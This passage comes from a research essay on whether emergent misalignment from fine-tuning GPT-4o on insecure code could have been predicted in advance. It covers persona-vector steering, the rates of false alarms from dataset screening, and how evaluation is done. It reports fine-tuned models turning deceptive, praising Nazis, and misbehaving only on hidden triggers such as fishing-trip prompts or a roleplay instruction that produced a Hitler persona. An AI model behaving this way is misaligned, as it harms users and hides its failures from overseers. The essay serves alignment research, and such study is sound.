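The best evidence for premise 2 comes from Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They gave each copy a description of a character, such as an Alex who intends to cause harm, and had it continue a scenario about that character. They did the same with a harmless character. They discarded incoherent or out-of-character text, then computed a direction as usual, from the difference in average activations between the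 two characters' texts.

This produced a working direction after 0.22% of the model's pretraining. Adding that early direction to the finished chat model also made its answers more evil. The method didn't need a misaligned fine-tune, and it gave similar results on a second model, Apertus-8B. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues took the "evil" trait from earlier work on persona vectors, which came after the discovery of emergent misalignment.

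They also did not test whether harmful training data move the model along the direction they found. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet still steered the model. So two quite different directions can both produce evil answers, and training on insecure code might move the model along neither.

An analyst at OpenAI could also have looked for features that are active on persona jailbreaks. The toxic persona feature is one, but Wang and colleagues tested this after they had already chosen it, and they don't report how many of the other 2.1 million features activate as strongly.

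### Insecure code against its controls

Premise 3 is about specificity. A tool that reacts to insecure code is of little use if it reacts equally to the harmless controls. Each control tests something different:

| Control | How it differs from the insecure-code data | What a tool must pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | The replies | The flaw in the reply |
| Insecure code for teaching | The requests | Whether the user asked for the flaw |
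| Compliance with harmful requests | Requests and replies | The difference between malice and obedience |

The main version of Li and colleagues' distance measure ignores the replies, so it fails the secure-code test. A tool that uses only the replies fails the teaching test because it ignores the prompts.

Wang and colleagues describe a measurement that could pass both tests. They add the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o and check whether this makes the replies in a dataset more probable. In terms of the training loss, which is lower when the model finds the replies more probable, the measurement is

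gain = (average loss without steering) − (average loss with steering)

A positive gain means the model could fit the data better by becoming more like the toxic persona, so training may push it that way. The calculation needs only the starting model, the data and the direction. Steering reduced the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and increased it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Wang and colleagues suggest using the measurement to predict which datasets will cause misalignment.

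The direction separated incorrect advice from correct advice with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.82 on single examples and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of incorrect cases. Wang and colleagues made two incorrect versions and one correct version of each advice dataset. If they included all three, a random ranking would score about 0.67, which would make 0.82 less impressive. The obvious baseline would be a language model that reads the advice. The researchers had also used misaligned models to select the direction, so the test was not blind.

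These scores are for advice data, and nobody appears to have published the gain for insecure code alongside the secure and teaching versions, though OpenAI could easily run that test. The nearest published comparison is discouraging, because the method that adds the data's average activations predicted almost the same jailbreak rate for insecure code as for secure code.

An analyst in January 2025 who tried a simpler way to imitate training, putting the examples into the prompt, could easily have concluded that the insecure-code dataset was safe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an experiment in which Afonin and colleagues used this method with examples of bad behaviour. Examples from medicine and security produced misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, but insecure code produced none.

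A forecaster using the rule that vulnerable code leads to malice would also have made a doubtful prediction about human-written code. Both the secure and insecure versions of PrimeVul, a collection of human-written code, barely activated toxic persona. Overall, the bad human-written datasets caused only slightly and inconsistently more misalignment than the good ones.

### Thinking to check for malice

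The surprise of the researchers surveyed before publication is strong evidence against premise 4, and so is the accidental discovery itself.

An autoencoder might have suggested the hypothesis, since the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the hundred whose activation rose most on the training data. But that ranking averages over nine datasets, eight of which contain bad advice, and in January 2025 the analyst would have had only the code dataset. The model fine-tuned on code also had the pattern of active features least like the others. Because the ranking requires a fine-tuned model, it could have supported an early warning but not a forecast made before fine-tuning.

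Deception would have been a more natural trait to check, because the flaws in the replies are hidden from the user. A forecast of more deception would have been partly right, though it would have missed other behavior, such as praise for Nazis. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, deception increased the most, by 23.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 on the study's general test of alignment.

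A company could also check every dataset for a fixed list of traits, including malice, so that no one has to guess which traits to look for. This would produce more false alarms. If a company checks for seven unrelated traits and each check wrongly flags 5% of harmless datasets, about 30% of harmless datasets will be flagged at least once (1 − 0.95⁷).

### False alarms among a thousand datasets

In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 fine-tuning datasets, 20 of which would cause broad misalignment. Its test catches 90% of the harmful datasets and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

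| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful datasets | 18 | 2 |
| 980 harmless datasets | 98 | 882 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag no more than 18 of the 980 harmless datasets, a rate of 1.8%. The proportion of correct alarms also depends heavily on how common harmful datasets are. In the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, about 22% of the test cases were positive, and at that frequency 72% of the same test's alarms would be correct. A tool can therefore do well on a benchmark and still give a company mostly false alarms if harmful datasets are rarer in practice.

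Their forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on a benchmark where half the cases were positive. If its errors were split evenly between misses and false alarms, it would flag about 14 of the company's harmful datasets and 297 harmless ones. The comparison is rough because the benchmark tests one failure mode at a time.

A low rate of correct alarms can be tolerable if checking them takes little work. In the example, the company could train and test small models on the 116 flagged datasets instead of all 1,000. But the tests would have to cover the right behavior. In January 2025, a follow-up that checked only for insecure code would have found the insecure code everyone expected and missed the broader misalignment.

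The evidence for a usable threshold is thin. Wang and colleagues did not set one for toxic persona, and they found that some faults, such as hallucination, increased with any fine-tuning, harmless or not. To be 95% confident that a test's false-alarm rate is below 1.8%, a company would have to try it on more than 160 harmless datasets without any false alarms. Domingues and colleagues trained models on 12 matched harmless datasets, which is a lot for this field. A tool could pass all 12 and still have a false-alarm rate as high as 22%.

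### What would have counted as emergent misalignment

Setting a threshold also requires agreement on the outcome to predict, and researchers still disagree about how to measure emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that in the original experiment, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight main questions, which Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on the 48 preregistered questions. A forecast of more than 10% would have been right for the first set and wrong for the second.

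Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on the insecure code. The average rate of misaligned answers on the eight questions was 0.00, so they found no emergent misalignment by the usual measure. This doesn't conflict with the finding that only much larger open models were consistently affected, because their largest model had 70 billion parameters. But they also tested specific behaviours, and discrimination rose by 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer is discriminatory. A forecast of "no emergent misalignment" could therefore have been right or wrong for the same models, depending on the test.

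The standard measure can also overcount misalignment. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes copies of Qwen3-4B trained on ordinary datasets about subjects such as finance, customer support and cybersecurity. The usual judge found misalignment in several of them, but some of the flagged answers were only poor advice from a small model, and others were database queries in reply to personal questions. The rates fell when the judge was told what each model had trained on and asked to count only signs of a generally misaligned character. This fix is sensible, but a judge that knows the training data can also dismiss real misalignment.

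In a comment on the post, Jan Betley replied that he had refined the original judge's instructions by hand for GPT-4o. He suggested that the difference between 5% and 15% matters little for showing that the effect exists, as long as somebody has read the answers, but matters a lot for comparing its strength across models. Forecasters need the stricter standard, because the same difference can determine whether a prediction counts as a false alarm or a success.

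Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is a deeper problem. Dubiński and colleagues made a dataset of recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the others were safe. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as before on a standard test of truthfulness. But when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

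If a tool had flagged the recipes, it would have been right, but its warning would have looked like a false alarm on the ordinary questions. But someone defending a bad tool could excuse any false alarm by claiming that the right trigger hadn't been found. The only fair solution is to choose the triggers in advance, for example by rewording every test question to match the format and subject of the training data.

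Some triggers would be hard to guess even then. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on facts from Hitler's biography. They included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, to try to keep the Hitler persona from appearing without that instruction. After training, the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" made some copies claim to be Hitler up to 90% of the time, while others never did.

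### A replay with older models and uninformed analysts

An organiser could recreate the conditions of January 2025 fairly closely, though not exactly. OpenAI could use the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, in which *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reproduced the effect. Outsiders would have to use an open model from before the discovery, such as Llama-3.1-70B, and would first need to check that the effect appears in it reliably enough to be worth predicting. The organiser would allow only tools published by 31 January 2025, with their published settings, and would use harmless datasets to set the alarm threshold before anybody examined the insecure code.

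The analysts should not know about emergent misalignment. They could be machine learning engineers from other specialities, who would say afterwards whether they had heard of it. Language models are easier to obtain, but one released after January 2025 might have learned the outcome in training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much this knowledge improves a model's score, but using only older models is simpler.

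The organiser shouldn't let the analysts search the web, even with a date limit. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters on about 390 forecasting questions and found that later information often got past them. Even an old page can hint at later events if the search returns it because of them. Paleka and colleagues describe a date-limited search that returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for fine-tuning risks might similarly favour old papers on personas because they later became important. A fixed collection of papers, selected by date and venue, would be safer.

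The organiser would hide the insecure code and its controls among perhaps 40 unrelated datasets, all with neutral names. As in the prediction challenge, a random half of the analysts would have the internal tools. All of them would give reasons for their predictions and would name the behaviours they expected before seeing any list. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* describes a way to check such reasons by splitting them into single claims and finding out when each became known. An analyst who mentioned toxic persona features would be drawing on later knowledge.

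A success would be impressive, particularly if the analysts with tools named malice for the insecure code but not for the teaching version. A failure would be harder to interpret, because older language models reason less well, and engineers who have never heard of emergent misalignment probably know less about alignment than the best researchers did at the time. The organiser would also choose which old tools to include while knowing which ones later proved useful. Including every tool that meets a published rule would reduce this problem but not remove it, because whoever writes the rule would have the same hindsight.

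The replay also couldn't show whether anyone would have examined the insecure code dataset at the time. Analysts in the replay would have several days and a reason to study 40 datasets closely. In January 2025, the insecure code was a small dataset left over from another project, and an interpretability team with limited time would have had little reason to choose it over thousands of others.
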